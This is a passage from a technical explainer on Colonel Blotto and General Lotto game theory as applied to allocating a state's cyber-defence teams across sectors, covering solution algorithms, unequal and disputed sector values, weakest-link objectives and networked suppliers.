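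An analyst who has a plan for each side can also measure how far the pair is from equilibrium, as Bichler and Ghosh do:

gap = most that any attack breaches against the defender's plan − least that the attacker's plan breaches against any defence

If the gap is zero, both plans are optimal. Otherwise the game value lies between the two numbers. For the defender's shuffled 5-4-3-2-1 and the attacker's shuffled 5-3-1-0-0, the numbers are 1.6 and 1.5, so a defender who could not solve the game would still know that no other plan can improve on the shuffled 5-4-3-2-1 by more than 0.1 of a group.

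Testing a plan only against the attacker's equilibrium strategy is a mistake, because a plan the attacker can exploit may look optimal. A plan that puts three teams on every group loses exactly 1.5 groups against that strategy, but two against an attacker who expects it. *Reducing the complexity of computing the values of a Nash equilibrium* (Chatterjee, Tiwari and Chatterjee, 2025) bases its method on this mistake. It has the defender play all its active allocations with equal probability and finds that the result still equals the game value, because the attacker in the calculation never leaves its equilibrium strategy. In the paper's example, four guerrillas win if they capture either of two arsenals guarded by four police. The guerrillas win with probability 0.8 at equilibrium, but they can win with probability 5/6 if they know that the police use equal probabilities.

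An analyst can also use the test to solve a game, through the double oracle method. The analyst starts with a few allocations for each side and solves the resulting small game as a linear programme. The next step is to find each side's best reply to the other's plan by dynamic programming, add both replies to the list and solve again. When neither reply improves on the current result, the plans are an exact equilibrium. The method often stops after examining a small fraction of the allocations.

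### Faster methods

Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *From Duels to Battlefields*, gave the first method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the numbers of teams and groups. It works with any group values and any rule for deciding the result in each group. They replace the probabilities of whole allocations with marginal distributions, which give the probability of sending each possible number of teams to each group. This leaves 80 unknowns for 15 teams over five groups.

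Some marginal distributions look acceptable but match no real plan. If every group received one team or five with equal probability, the average total would be 15, but no allocation that gives every group one or five teams adds up to 15. Ruling out all such cases takes an exponential number of constraints. Ahmadinejad and colleagues therefore use the ellipsoid method, which at each step needs only one constraint that the current guess breaks. A dynamic programme like the one above can find it.

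The method is far too slow to use. *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game* (Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) gives a running time on the order of N¹²K⁴ for N teams and K groups, while *Sampling Equilibria* (Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) gives N¹³K¹⁴. Even the lower figure comes to about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps for 15 teams and five groups.

Behnezhad and colleagues found a programme small enough for ordinary solvers by representing allocations as paths. Each point on a path is the number of teams the defender has assigned so far, and each arrow assigns some teams to the next group. The allocation 4-4-3-2-2 is the path through the totals 0, 4, 8, 11, 13 and 15. A mixed strategy is one unit of flow from start to finish, and the amount that follows each path is the probability of that allocation. The only other requirement is that the flow into each intermediate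 point equals the flow out of it, which rules out marginal distributions that no mixed strategy could produce.

For 15 teams over five groups, the drawing has 440 usable arrows, so the programme has 440 flow variables, compared with 3,876 probabilities in the direct one. It also needs fewer attack constraints, because the recurrence for best(i, t) can be written as a set of inequalities, with best(5, 9) as the loss to minimise. In general, the programme has on the order of N²K variables and constraints, and Behnezhad and colleagues prove that no linear programme for the general problem can have a lower order. Splitting the solver's flow into paths gives the list of allocations to play.

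On a dual-core computer with 8 GB of memory, solving a game of 20 teams against 20 over ten groups took under four seconds, and 30 against 30 over 20 groups took just over nine minutes. With equal group values, the payoffs were very close to those of the divisible game. The method also covers a state with several kinds of resource, such as investigators and money, but with two kinds the size of the problem rises to the order of N⁴K.

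Beaglehole and colleagues' algorithm plays the game against itself many times instead of solving the linear programme. In every round each side picks an allocation at random, giving less probability to allocations that would have done badly in earlier rounds. The mix of allocations played over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium. A large game has too many allocations to store a probability for each one, but each probability is proportional to a product of one factor per group. The algorithm can therefore draw the number of teams for one group at a time, using a table much like the one for best(i, t).

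The result is approximate, with error ε. The running time grows roughly as NK²/ε² when N is at most of the order of K². When teams greatly outnumber groups, a second version takes time of the order of K⁴ log⁴(N)/ε⁶, so doubling the number of teams barely changes the time but halving the error multiplies it by 64. Valles and Beaglehole (2024), in *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting*, have since implemented the approach for election spending.

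Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2026), in *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games*, timed a linear programme built on the same kind of flow against a different self-play algorithm. The groups had unequal values, and a side's chance of winning a group equalled its share of the units there:

| Groups | Units on each side | Linear programme | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 125 v 70 | 80 minutes | 2 minutes |
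| 40 | 150 v 100 | 90 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 50 | 200 v 100 | Unsolved after 7 hours | 2 hours 38 minutes |

The self-play runs stopped when the gap fell below 0.002, on a scale where all the groups together are worth 1. This error is smaller than the error in any estimate of a rival's capacity, so the approximation is good enough for a state to use.

Afiouni and colleagues study a game in which a second contest follows in each group after the allocation. For example, a state that has sent three teams to the hospitals must still choose which hospital systems to watch, while the attacker chooses which to attack. The paper shows that if units are indivisible and the total payoff is the sum of the groups' payoffs, an equilibrium always exists and a linear programme can find it. For divisible units, it considers only fixed allocations, which a government may find easier to carry out than random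 ones. An equilibrium in fixed allocations may not exist, even when payoffs change smoothly with the amounts allocated. It does exist if the attacker has no units to divide and each group's payoff is proportional to the defender's units there.

The approach that needs the least computation produces approximate plans with a bound on their error. *Efficient Computation of Approximate Equilibria in Discrete Colonel Blotto Games*, by Vu, Loiseau and Silva, gives plans for whole units, with an error that shrinks as the number of groups grows. A dynamic programme that finds the best reply then measures the actual error in a given case, which may be well below the bound. For divisible capacity, Vu and colleagues later proposed independent uniform draws, which have a similar bound even when the two sides value the groups differently. With only five groups, the best-reply test is a better guide to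 the error than either bound.

For divisible capacity, Bichler and Ghosh proved in November 2026 that an algorithm can approximate the equilibrium for any capacities and group values in time that grows as the fifth or sixth power of 1/ε, where ε is the error. An error of 1% therefore implies more than 10¹⁰ steps. Their second algorithm finds an exact equilibrium in time proportional to the number of groups, provided no group's share of the total value exceeds half the capacity ratio. At a ratio of 0.6, the limit is 30% of the total value.

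When both sides allocate whole units, the methods guaranteed to find an equilibrium all require one side's gain to be the other's loss. Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, drop that assumption and let each side's payoff in a group rise in a few steps as it commits more. Under these conditions, even with two groups, finding an approximate equilibrium is as hard as in general two-player games, for which no polynomial-time method is known. The defender's worst-case guarantee is still easy to compute because it depends only on the defender's own losses.

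### Minimum and maximum allocations

A government may face limits on how many teams it can assign to each group. A law may promise every sector at least two teams, or a hospital network may have room for only four. These limits are easy to add. In the direct programme, the analyst deletes the allocations that break them. In the flow programme, the analyst deletes the arrows that assign too few or too many teams, and in the best-reply test, the analyst restricts a to the permitted range.

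No such rule can lower the defender's expected loss, but some cost nothing. For 15 defence teams against nine, with equal values, the costs are:

| Rule for the defender | An optimal plan, with portions assigned by lot | Groups lost |
|---|---|---|
| None, or 1 to 5 teams per group | 5-5-3-1-1 (2/3), 5-3-3-3-1 (1/3) | 1.50 |
| At least 2 per group | 5-4-2-2-2 (3/5), 4-4-3-2-2 (2/5) | 1.68 |
| At most 4 per group | 4-4-4-2-1 | 1.70 |
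| 2 to 4 per group | 4-4-3-2-2 | 1.80 |
| Exactly 3 per group | 3-3-3-3-3 | 2.00 |

If the state promises two teams per sector, it loses 0.18 of a group, which is more than it would lose by giving up one team and less than by giving up two.

The defender loses less when the attacker needs a minimum number of teams for each operation. If a serious operation against any group needs at least five attack teams, an attacker with nine can hit only one group at a time. A defender who splits its teams 10-2-1-1-1 and draws lots for which group gets which number then loses 0.8 of a group on average. If an operation needs at least four teams, the attacker can hit two groups, the best plan is a 6-6-1-1-1 split assigned by lot, and the average loss is 1.2 groups. The usual figure of 1.5 applies when a single attack team can achieve something on its own.

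Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations*, study this kind of limit in the General Lotto game, where one side may commit resources to only one contest at a time. They calculate a lower and an upper bound on what the other side can guarantee itself. Their example has three contests worth a half, a third and a sixth of the total, and the unrestricted side, here the defender, has a capacity of 1:

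| Attacker's capacity | Defender's share if the attacker must pick one contest | Defender's share in the ordinary game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Between 0.796 and 0.800 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

The limit hurts a strong attacker most, since it can never win more than the most valuable contest. A weak attacker with a capacity of 0.1 loses almost nothing. In the strategy behind the upper bound, that attacker picks the least valuable contest 55% of the time, because the defender spreads its capacity in proportion to value and so guards that contest least.

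## When the groups are not worth the same

Equal value is a strong assumption when the groups range from hospitals to small firms. Suppose a ministry scores the harm from losing each group, giving hospitals 5 points, banks 4, energy firms 3, local government 2 and small firms 1, for a total of 15. The state still has 15 defence teams and the rival 9 attack teams. For now, the rival values the groups as the state does.

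### Defence in proportion to value

In the General Lotto game, where each side must respect its capacity only on average, this problem has a simple solution for any group values. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, derive it as a special case of a wider theorem and trace closely related versions back to 1980. With D for the stronger side's capacity, r for the capacity ratio and sᵢ for group i's share of the total value, the strategies are:

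defender's amount on group i = a uniform draw between 0 and 2 × D × sᵢ

attacker's amount on group i = 0 with probability 1 − r, otherwise a uniform draw over the same range

The defender's average on a group is therefore D × sᵢ, which is proportional to the group's value. With 15 teams and 15 points, each group gets on average as many teams as it has points:

| Group | Value | Range of the defender's draw | Defender's average | Attacker's average |
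|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 5 | 0 to 10 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Banks | 4 | 0 to 8 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Energy firms | 3 | 0 to 6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Local government | 2 | 0 to 4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Small firms | 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 0.6 |

An attacker who sends one team to the hospitals has a 1/10 chance of gaining 5 points, or half a point on average. One team sent to the small firms has a 1/2 chance of gaining 1 point, which is also half a point on average. In every group, each extra team adds the same half point up to the top of the group's range and nothing beyond it, so nine teams gain at most 4.5 points on average. Against the attacker's strategy, each defence team saves at most 0.3 of a point on average wherever it goes, and the defender can keep at most 10.5 points, which means losing at least 4.5. The defender's expected loss is therefore 4.5 points when both sides play optimally.

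A loss of 4.5 points out of 15 is 30%, the same share the defender loses when all groups are equally valuable. Schwartz and colleagues found the same result in the Blotto game and called it remarkable. Unequal values change where the state should send its teams, but not the share of the total it should expect to lose.

The defender can carry out this plan with exactly 15 teams every time. It sorts the groups into three bundles worth 5 points each: the hospitals alone, the banks with the small firms, and the energy firms with local government. The trio method from the equal-value game then gives each bundle an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, with the three amounts adding up to 15. Within a bundle, the groups share the amount in proportion to their values. If the draw gives 2 teams to the hospitals, 7 to the banks' bundle and 6 to the energy firms' bundle, the hospitals get 2 teams,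 the banks 5.6, the small firms 1.4, the energy firms 3.6 and local government 2.4.

Whole teams can do as well, provided that the attacker also uses whole teams and ties count as half. One suitable plan, with the groups in the usual order, is:

| Allocations | Probability of each |
|---|---|
| 1-7-5-1-1 and 9-1-1-3-1 | 1/5 |
| 3-5-3-3-1 and 7-3-3-1-1 | 1/6 |
| 5-7-1-1-1, 5-5-1-3-1, 5-3-5-1-1 and 5-1-5-3-1 | 1/20 |
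| 3-5-5-1-1 and 7-3-1-3-1 | 1/30 |

The hospitals then have 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 teams with equal probability, the banks 1, 3, 5 or 7, the energy firms 1, 3 or 5, local government 1 or 3, and the small firms always 1. Each attack team again gains at most half a point. The plan is much weaker against a rival that can split its teams. Such a rival can gain an average of 6 points by sending slightly more than three teams to one group and slightly more than one to each of the others.

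### What the wrong values cost

Suppose the defender ignores the scores and keeps the equal-value plan, placing a uniform amount between 0 and 6 on every group. An attacker who knows the true values expects to gain 5/6 of a point per team at the hospitals, 4/6 at the banks and only 1/6 at the small firms. It sends six teams to the hospitals, which it always breaches, and three to the banks, which it breaches half the time. The expected loss is 5 + 2 = 7 points, compared with 4.5 under the proportional plan. A defender using the right values would have the same expected loss with only 9.6 teams, so assuming equal values wastes more than a third of the state's capacity.

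The opposite mistake loses the state just as many points. If the groups are actually worth 3 points each but the state uses the proportional plan for values of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the attacker targets the groups the state defends least. Two teams always breach the small firms, and four always breach local government. The remaining three breach the energy firms half the time, so the state loses 7.5 points on average.

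A defender that does not know which scores are right can plan for values halfway between them:

| Values the defender plans for | Points lost if the true values are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Points lost if every group is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 7.0 | 4.5 |

The halfway plan is never the best, but it never loses more than 6 points. All these figures respect a simple limit, which follows from the return that each attack team can earn:

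points lost ≤ 4.5 × the largest ratio of a group's true value to its assumed value

Here both sets of values must add up to 15. If the state undervalues no group by more than a factor of 1.2, its expected loss is at most 5.4. Overvaluing a group does harm only because it means undervaluing others.

### Why modellers assume equal values

One of the three main reasons modellers treat all groups alike is mathematical convenience. With equal values, the analyst can ignore the order of the portions, which makes the calculation much smaller. *A Genetic Algorithm approach to Asymmetrical Blotto Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2021) describes values that are constant across battlefields and players as the usual choice in classical versions of the game, but draws each side's values at random instead. Convenience is not evidence that hospitals and small firms matter equally, and the three-bundle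 plan is hardly more complicated than the equal-value plan.

Another reason to assume equal values is missing data. A ministry may have no estimate of what a week without bank payments would cost, and any scores it invented would look more precise than they were. Equal values are the right input if neither side can tell the groups apart, because the payoff is a sum and each group then has the same expected value. But they are a poor input if the rival knows more than the state. For example, a rival that has spent months inside hospital networks may have a good idea of what shutting them down would do. The limit above also shows that the state does not need precise figures. Scores that are wrong by a tenth or two raise the loss by about that proportion, while ignoring a fivefold difference raises it from 4.5 to 7.

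The remaining reason for valuing the groups equally is moral. A government may hold that the owner of a small firm deserves as much protection as a hospital patient. But giving people equal weight does not make the groups equally valuable. If a breach of the hospitals harms 500,000 people and a breach of the small firms harms 100,000 people equally badly, counting every person the same makes the hospitals worth five times as much.

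A government may instead want to give every group the same chance of escaping a breach. The proportional plan does this better than the equal-value plan. Under the proportional plan, each group is breached with probability 0.3 when both sides play the General Lotto solution. Under the equal-value plan, an attacker who knows the true values breaches the hospitals every time, the banks half the time and the other three groups never.

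The moral argument succeeds if the government really regards the loss of every sector as equally bad, however many people are affected. A group's value is then a judgement about priorities that data on harm could not refute, so the state should play the equal-value plan and expect to lose 1.5 groups.

### What mathematicians have solved in the exact game

The Blotto game requires using exactly the available capacity every time, and unequal values make this much harder. Gross and Wagner's 1950 solution for two groups covers any values and any capacities. Suppose only the hospitals, worth 5, and the banks, worth 4, are at risk. The defender puts 10 teams on the hospitals and 5 on the banks with probability 5/9, and the reverse with probability 4/9. The attacker sends all nine teams to the hospitals with probability 4/9 and to the banks with probability 5/9. The expected loss is 5 × 4/9, or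 about 2.2 points. The attacker targets the less valuable group more often because the defender more often puts the 10 teams on the hospitals.

For equal capacities and three or more groups, Oliver Gross found a solution in another 1950 memorandum, and Jean-François Laslier gave a version of it in 2002. As Kovenock and Roberson explain, the player sorts the groups into three bundles and draws a triangle whose side lengths equal the bundles' values. The player then picks a random point inside the triangle's inscribed circle and measures its distance from each side. The products of each distance and its side's length always add up to twice the triangle's area, so a player who divides its capacity in proportion to these products always uses exactly all of it. The point must come from a distribution that makes each distance uniform, and one of the solutions that Borel and Ville published in 1938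 for three equal groups provides it.

The method works only if no bundle is worth more than half the total. If one group is worth more than half, two equal sides both put everything on it, because all the other groups together are worth less.

The stronger side's marginal distributions do not depend on the weaker side's capacity, so a defender with 15 teams can use the same method against an attacker with nine. With bundles of 5, 5 and 5 points, for example, the triangle has equal sides. The drawback of bundling is that the banks and the small firms always receive teams in the ratio 4 to 1, so an attacker who learns how many teams are at the small firms also knows how many are at the banks. Caroline Thomas avoided this by replacing the triangle with an irregular polygon with one side for each group, but this works only for some sets of values.

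The weaker side is harder to deal with because it allocates nothing to some groups. Schwartz and colleagues avoid this difficulty by requiring several groups of each value. Each side gives every class of equally valued groups a fixed share of its resources, proportional to the class's total value, and then plays Roberson's equal-value solution within each class. Each class must contain more than 2/r groups, so at least four when the ratio r is 0.6.

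Suppose a state has four hospital networks worth 2 points each and seven smaller groups worth 1 point each. The state always puts 8 teams on the hospital networks and 7 on the rest. The attacker puts 4.8 of its 9 teams on the hospital networks and 4.2 on the rest, and the state loses 4.5 of its 15 points. Either side can announce these totals without doing worse, since the result depends only on the marginal distributions. The example with groups worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points has only one group of each value and is far from meeting the condition.

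Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022), in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings*, replaced this requirement with an exact test. Each side has a list of groups, a range for each group and a probability of skipping it, and the averages add up to its capacity. They show that the side can turn the list into allocations that always use exactly its capacity if, and only if, no range is longer than that capacity. For shared values the attacker is the side that may fail, and the test becomes:

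largest group's share of the total value ≤ r/2

Bichler and Ghosh's exact algorithm requires this condition. The example narrowly fails it, because the hospitals have a third of the total value and the limit is 0.3. In the General Lotto solution, the attacker would send up to 10 teams to the hospitals, but it has only nine.

Failing the test makes almost no difference here. The defender's plan is still feasible, so its expected loss is at most 4.5 points. The attacker can switch to a slightly different plan that passes the test, attacking the hospitals with probability 0.58 and an amount between 0 and 9, and every other group with probability 0.64 and the same range as before. This guarantees the attacker 4.48 points, so the value of the game lies between 4.48 and 4.5. With ten attack teams, the test is passed and the loss is exactly 5.

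The General Lotto figure is badly wrong when the values are very uneven. Suppose the hospitals are worth 11 points and the other four groups 1 point each. General Lotto still gives a loss of 4.5 points, but it assumes the attacker can send as many as 22 teams to the hospitals, and the attacker has only nine. In the Blotto game, the defender can secure the hospitals by putting slightly more than nine teams on them, and divide the remaining six or so among the other groups. Even if the attacker sends all nine teams to those four groups, it gains only 2.7 points on average.

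For divisible capacities and values that both sides share, the position is:

| Capacities | Group values | Solved by |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Two groups of any value | Gross and Wagner |
| Equal | Any | Gross, then Laslier |
| Unequal | All the same | Roberson |
| Unequal | More than 2/r groups of each value | Schwartz and colleagues |
| Unequal | No group worth more than r/2 of the total | Perchet and colleagues, approximately; Bichler and Ghosh, exactly |
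| Unequal | Several different values and one group above r/2 | Bichler and Ghosh, approximately |

No exact solution is known for the last row with three or more groups. That row includes states with one dominant target, such as a national payment system. When defences can only be assigned in whole teams and the groups have unequal values, there is no general formula, but the linear programme and faster related methods can solve any particular case.

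### When the rival wants something else

So far the rival has valued each group as much as the state does. But a rival that wants money may care most about the banks while the state fears most for the hospitals. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of industrial espionage, where an attacker who steals trade secrets or sabotages a competitor's network may gain more or less than the defender loses.

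*Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (2021) notes that multiplying all of one side's values by the same number leaves the equilibrium strategies unchanged. A ransomware gang that gains only a tenth of the harm it causes in every group therefore has the same best strategies as one that gains all of it. If the two sides disagree about the groups' relative values, however, the game is no longer zero-sum, since moving an attack from a hospital to a bank may benefit both.

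Suppose the state's values are still 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, while the rival's are 3, 6, 3, 2 and 1. Kovenock and Roberson solve the General Lotto game for any pair of values. As long as the defender remains the stronger side in every group, as it does here, their solution gives:

defender's average on group i = D × aᵢ

share of the state's value lost = (r/2) ÷ [sum over all groups of aᵢ²/sᵢ]

Here aᵢ is group i's share of the total value to the rival and sᵢ is its share of the total value to the state. The state now allocates its teams according to the rival's values, with an average of 3 on the hospitals and 6 on the banks. Otherwise, if the banks were too lightly defended for what the rival could gain there, it would send all its teams to them. The rival sends teams to the banks with probability 0.80, to the hospitals with probability 0.32 and to each other group with probability 0.54.

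The sum in the formula equals 1 when the sides agree and is larger when they do not, so disagreement helps the defender. In the example, the sum is 1.12, which lowers the expected loss from 4.5 points to 4.0.

In Ferdowsi and colleagues' smart-city model, an attacker who does not know how failures spread also disagrees with the defender about relative values. The defender's small gain there corresponds to a sum only slightly above 1.

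### What is left of the minimax guarantee

The state still has a guarantee, but it no longer gets it by playing an equilibrium strategy. Its own values define a zero-sum game against an imaginary rival who wants to do as much harm as possible. The proportional plan for 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 limits the loss in that game to 4.5 points, and this limit holds whatever the real rival wants. The plan that follows the rival's values has no such protection:

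| Defender's average teams per group | Points lost if the rival plays its part in the equilibrium | Most points that any rival with nine teams can take |
|---|---|---|
| 5-4-3-2-1 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 3-6-3-2-1 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The 6.5 comes from six teams on the hospitals and three on the energy firms. A rival does not have to be malicious to choose this attack. Against the 3-6-3-2-1 plan, each attack team earns the rival half a point by its own valuation wherever it goes, so the rival loses nothing by choosing the attack that hurts the state most. In a zero-sum game this indifference is harmless to the state, because attacks that give the rival the same gain also cause the state the same loss.

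The state would gain about 0.2 of a point by switching to the equilibrium plan but would risk losing 2 more points. It would also need to know what the rival wants, which is harder to establish than what the state itself fears. The state is better off planning on its own values unless it has very good evidence about the rival and can rely on the rival to mix its attacks as the equilibrium requires.

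A further difficulty is that the equilibrium may not be unique. Kovenock and Roberson construct a General Lotto game between two sides with equal capacities. They agree about groups that make up a tenth of the total value. Each of the remaining groups is worth nine times as much to one side as to the other, and each side has the same number of favourites. The game has five equilibria with different payoffs, measured as the share of its own total value that each side wins:

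| Equilibrium | One side's share | The other side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.93 |

In the most lopsided equilibrium, the side that does well commits about two-thirds of its capacity to groups it hardly values. The other side values those groups most, so it commits 97% of its own capacity to them and leaves the first side's favourites almost uncontested. Either side could use this strategy, and the model does not determine which one does. The extra equilibria survive small changes to the values or capacities, so they do not depend on the exact numbers chosen.

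The method Schwartz and colleagues use carries over in part to sides with different values, but the unique payoff does not, although they claim that their results extend straightforwardly if each side knows the other's values. Unlike in a zero-sum game, the two sides might prepare for different equilibria, and the resulting pair of strategies need not be an equilibrium.

Even less is known about the Blotto version. In the General Lotto solution to the example with the banks, the attacker sends them up to 12 teams, so no equilibrium of the Blotto game has the same marginal distributions. Vu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had proved or disproved that every Blotto game of this kind has an equilibrium. Perchet and colleagues relied on a general theorem about discontinuous games to show that one exists, but Bichler and Ghosh point out that the theorem's conditions can fail in Blotto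 games. Bichler and Ghosh's own direct proof covers only games in which both sides value the groups the same way. When the two sides' values are close enough and no group is too large, their algorithm can find an exact equilibrium.

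## When one breach is enough or extra defence only improves the odds

The expected loss of 1.5 groups depends on two assumptions. The first is that the groups count separately, so losing the banks does the same harm whether or not the hospitals are also lost. The second is that the side that commits more to a group always wins it. Neither assumption holds for every attack, and dropping either one can change both the defender's best plan and its expected loss.

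### When the defender must hold every group

Suppose the five groups share one network, and a rival that breaks into any of them can reach the records of all five. The defender then succeeds only if it keeps the rival out of every group. Game theorists call this a weakest-link objective. *A Formal and Deployable Gaming Operation to Defend IT/OT Networks* (Pal, Bluestein and colleagues, 2025) applies it to power grids and factories, and cites the 2021 attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline as a case where one compromised point was enough to disrupt the business.

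Paarporn and Marden give the solution when each side must respect its capacity only on average, as in the General Lotto game. With D defence teams, A attack teams and n groups:

chance of losing no group = D/(2 × n × A) if D is less than n × A

chance of losing no group = 1 − (n × A)/(2 × D) otherwise

This is the ordinary General Lotto formula with the attacker's capacity multiplied by the number of groups. Nine attack teams against five groups count as 45, so a defender with 15 teams has a 15/90, or 1/6, chance of losing no group. It needs 45 teams for an even chance and 225 for a 90% chance.

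In equilibrium, the attacker picks one group at random and sends it a random amount between 0 and 18 teams. The defender protects no group two times in three. Otherwise it gives all five groups the same random amount, also between 0 and 18. This is odd advice for a government, but a thin defence of every group would be worthless. For example, the plan that limits the loss to 1.5 groups in the ordinary game never puts more than six teams on a group, so an attacker can always get in by sending six teams to any one group.

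A state with 15 teams cannot put 18 on every group, so it cannot carry out this plan. But a strict limit on both sides does not improve its chances. The attacker can send all nine teams to one random group with probability 5/6, and otherwise split them 2-2-2-2-1 at random. If the state puts nine or more teams on one group, it survives the concentrated attack one time in five but always loses to the split attack. If no group has nine teams, the state always loses to the concentrated attack. Either way, its chance of winning is at most 1/6, even if it wins ties.

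The number of groups, which hardly matters in the ordinary game at these capacities, now matters a great deal:

| Groups that must all hold | Chance of losing none, 15 teams against 9 | Defence teams needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 9 |
| 2 | 42% | 18 |
| 3 | 28% | 27 |
| 5 | 17% | 45 |
| 10 | 8% | 90 |

Removing an entry point can therefore help more than hiring teams. If the state moved two of the five groups off the shared network, the chance that the other three all avoid a breach would rise from 17% to 28% with the same 15 teams, provided that the rival kept attacking only those three.

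Many states fall between the two objectives because they could cope with losing two groups but not three. Paarporn and Marden report that exact strategies for the related majority objective, where a side must win more than half the contests, are known only when there are three contests. A linear programme can still solve a case with whole teams. It uses the same table of patterns, but each entry becomes the chance of losing three or more groups. The faster methods no longer work because they depend on adding up separate results for each group.

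### Shared suppliers and networks

Groups often depend on one another through a few suppliers, and if there is a backup supplier, an attacker may have to breach both to disconnect them. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity*, study a defender who must keep a network connected. The attacker has to win every point in some cut set, a set of points whose loss splits the network, while the defender has to hold only one point in each cut set. In every equilibrium, the attacker strikes at most one cut set, and the defender guards one randomly chosen point in each.

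Their measure of the defender's strength depends on the sum of 1/(number of points in the set) over the smallest cut sets. A service with one supplier adds 1 to the sum, one with two adds 1/2, and one with three adds 1/3. Both sides in their game pay for each unit they use. If instead each side's capacity binds on average, and the cut sets do not overlap, the same sum replaces n in the weakest-link formula.

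Suppose the five groups all depend on electricity, a payment network and a cloud company:

| Suppliers | Sum | Chance that all three services survive, 15 teams against 9 |
|---|---|---|
| One for each service | 3 | 28% |
| A backup for payments and cloud | 2 | 42% |
| A backup for all three | 1.5 | 55% |

Three backups help as much as doubling the defence from 15 teams to 30, but only if they are independent. If both cloud companies run the same software and one flaw lets an attacker into both, they count as one point.

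*The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games* (Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden, 2023) models links between targets, where the defender keeps a link only if it holds both ends. Suppose each of the five groups is linked to the same supplier and can work only if both it and the supplier are secure. With 15 teams against 9, the defender keeps 15/36 of the links on average, or 42%, compared with 70% of the groups in the ordinary game.

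The best defence allocates teams in proportion to each point's number of links, so half go to the supplier and a tenth to each group. The total number of teams is random, and one time in six it is zero. The attacker chooses with equal probability between sending all its teams to the supplier and spreading them evenly over the five groups. The 42% guarantee is the same for every network whose points fall into two camps with links only between the camps, including a star, a line and a tree. In any other network the defender can guarantee at least as much, and Aghajan and colleagues conclude that more connected networks look easier to defend. That conclusion fits a defender trying to save as many links as possible, but not a network in which each link lets an intruder spread.

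The contests can also be kinds of attack on a single system. In Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, the attacker has separate teams for each kind of attack, and the defender has several kinds of team, each with its own effectiveness against each attack. The defender must withstand all of them. For two kinds of attack, with specialists who can stop only the first and generalists who can work on either, the attacker's relative strength is:

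α = A₁/(D₁ + s × w × D₂) + A₂/((1 − s) × D₂)

Here D₁ is the number of specialists, D₂ is the number of generalists, and s is the share of generalists that the defender assigns to the first attack. Generalists have effectiveness w against the first attack and 1 against the second. If α is above 1, the defender's chance is 1/(2α).

Suppose six attack teams specialise in phishing and three in malware, while the state has five phishing specialists and ten generalists who are 80% as good as the specialists against phishing. If the generalists work only on malware, α is 1.5 and the state has a 33% chance of holding out. The best division moves 3.7 of the ten generalists to phishing, which lowers α to 1.23 and raises the chance to 41%. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn proved the result for two kinds of attack. In a test with five kinds, their upper and lower limits on the defender's chance differed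 by less than 0.00000003.

### When both sides choose how much to spend

Governments have fixed capacities in a crisis but can choose how much to build over several years. *Strategic Cyberwarfare* (Lillethun and Sharma, 2024) models two countries that pay for each unit of attack or defence, with no fixed total. In this model, a group is a set of systems that share one way in. The attacker enters a group if it invests more there than the defender, and can then reach every linked system at no further cost.

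The result depends on each side's effective value, which is what the systems are worth to it divided by its cost per unit of effort. If all the systems are linked, the defender's value is also divided by the number of ways in. The side with the lower effective value sometimes invests nothing, but it does so less often when the two values are closer.

Suppose the loss of each of five groups would cost the state as much as 20 team-months of work and be worth 2 team-months to the rival. The model then gives these results, with costs in team-months:

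| Links between the five groups | Chance of an attack | State's average spending on defence | Average damage | Total cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% on each group | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| All connected to one central supplier | 20% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All connected to one another | 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |

In the last row, the rival chooses one group at random and the state defends all five, as in the weakest-link game. The state can draw a separate amount for each group instead of using the same amount everywhere, because the rival attacks only one group.

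In what Lillethun and Sharma call a star network, one central supplier serves all the groups. The rival can attack either the supplier or all the groups directly at once, however many groups there are. Both sides spend as much on the supplier as on all the groups together. Lillethun and Sharma conclude that stars tend to suit the defender, and the table supports this if the alternative is a fully connected network. Leaving the groups unconnected is cheaper still.

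If the fully connected network had ten ways in instead of five, the state's cost would rise from 50 to 100, the whole value of the groups, and the rival would always attack. With more than ten, the rival has the higher effective value, and cheaper defence makes both sides spend more while the state's total cost stays at 100. When the state has the higher effective value, halving its cost per unit of defence halves the chance of an attack.

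Lillethun and Sharma use this to explain the rise of cyber conflict. If states value their critical systems more than their rivals do, and the cost of attack has fallen faster than the cost of defence, the two effective values have moved closer together and both sides spend more. The explanation is plausible, but they give no data on either side's costs.

In an extension of the model, the attacker chooses how many systems to enter after breaking in, and the defender may discover the attacker in each one. An attacker with no interest in quick gains, who faces a 10% risk of discovery per system, would enter about nine systems even if the network had a hundred. An attacker whose immediate gain is at least 14% of its long-term gain would enter all of them. The defender may prefer the larger attack if it cares more about long-term losses than the attacker does about long-term gains, because the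 greater chance of discovery can outweigh the immediate damage.

### When extra defence only improves the odds

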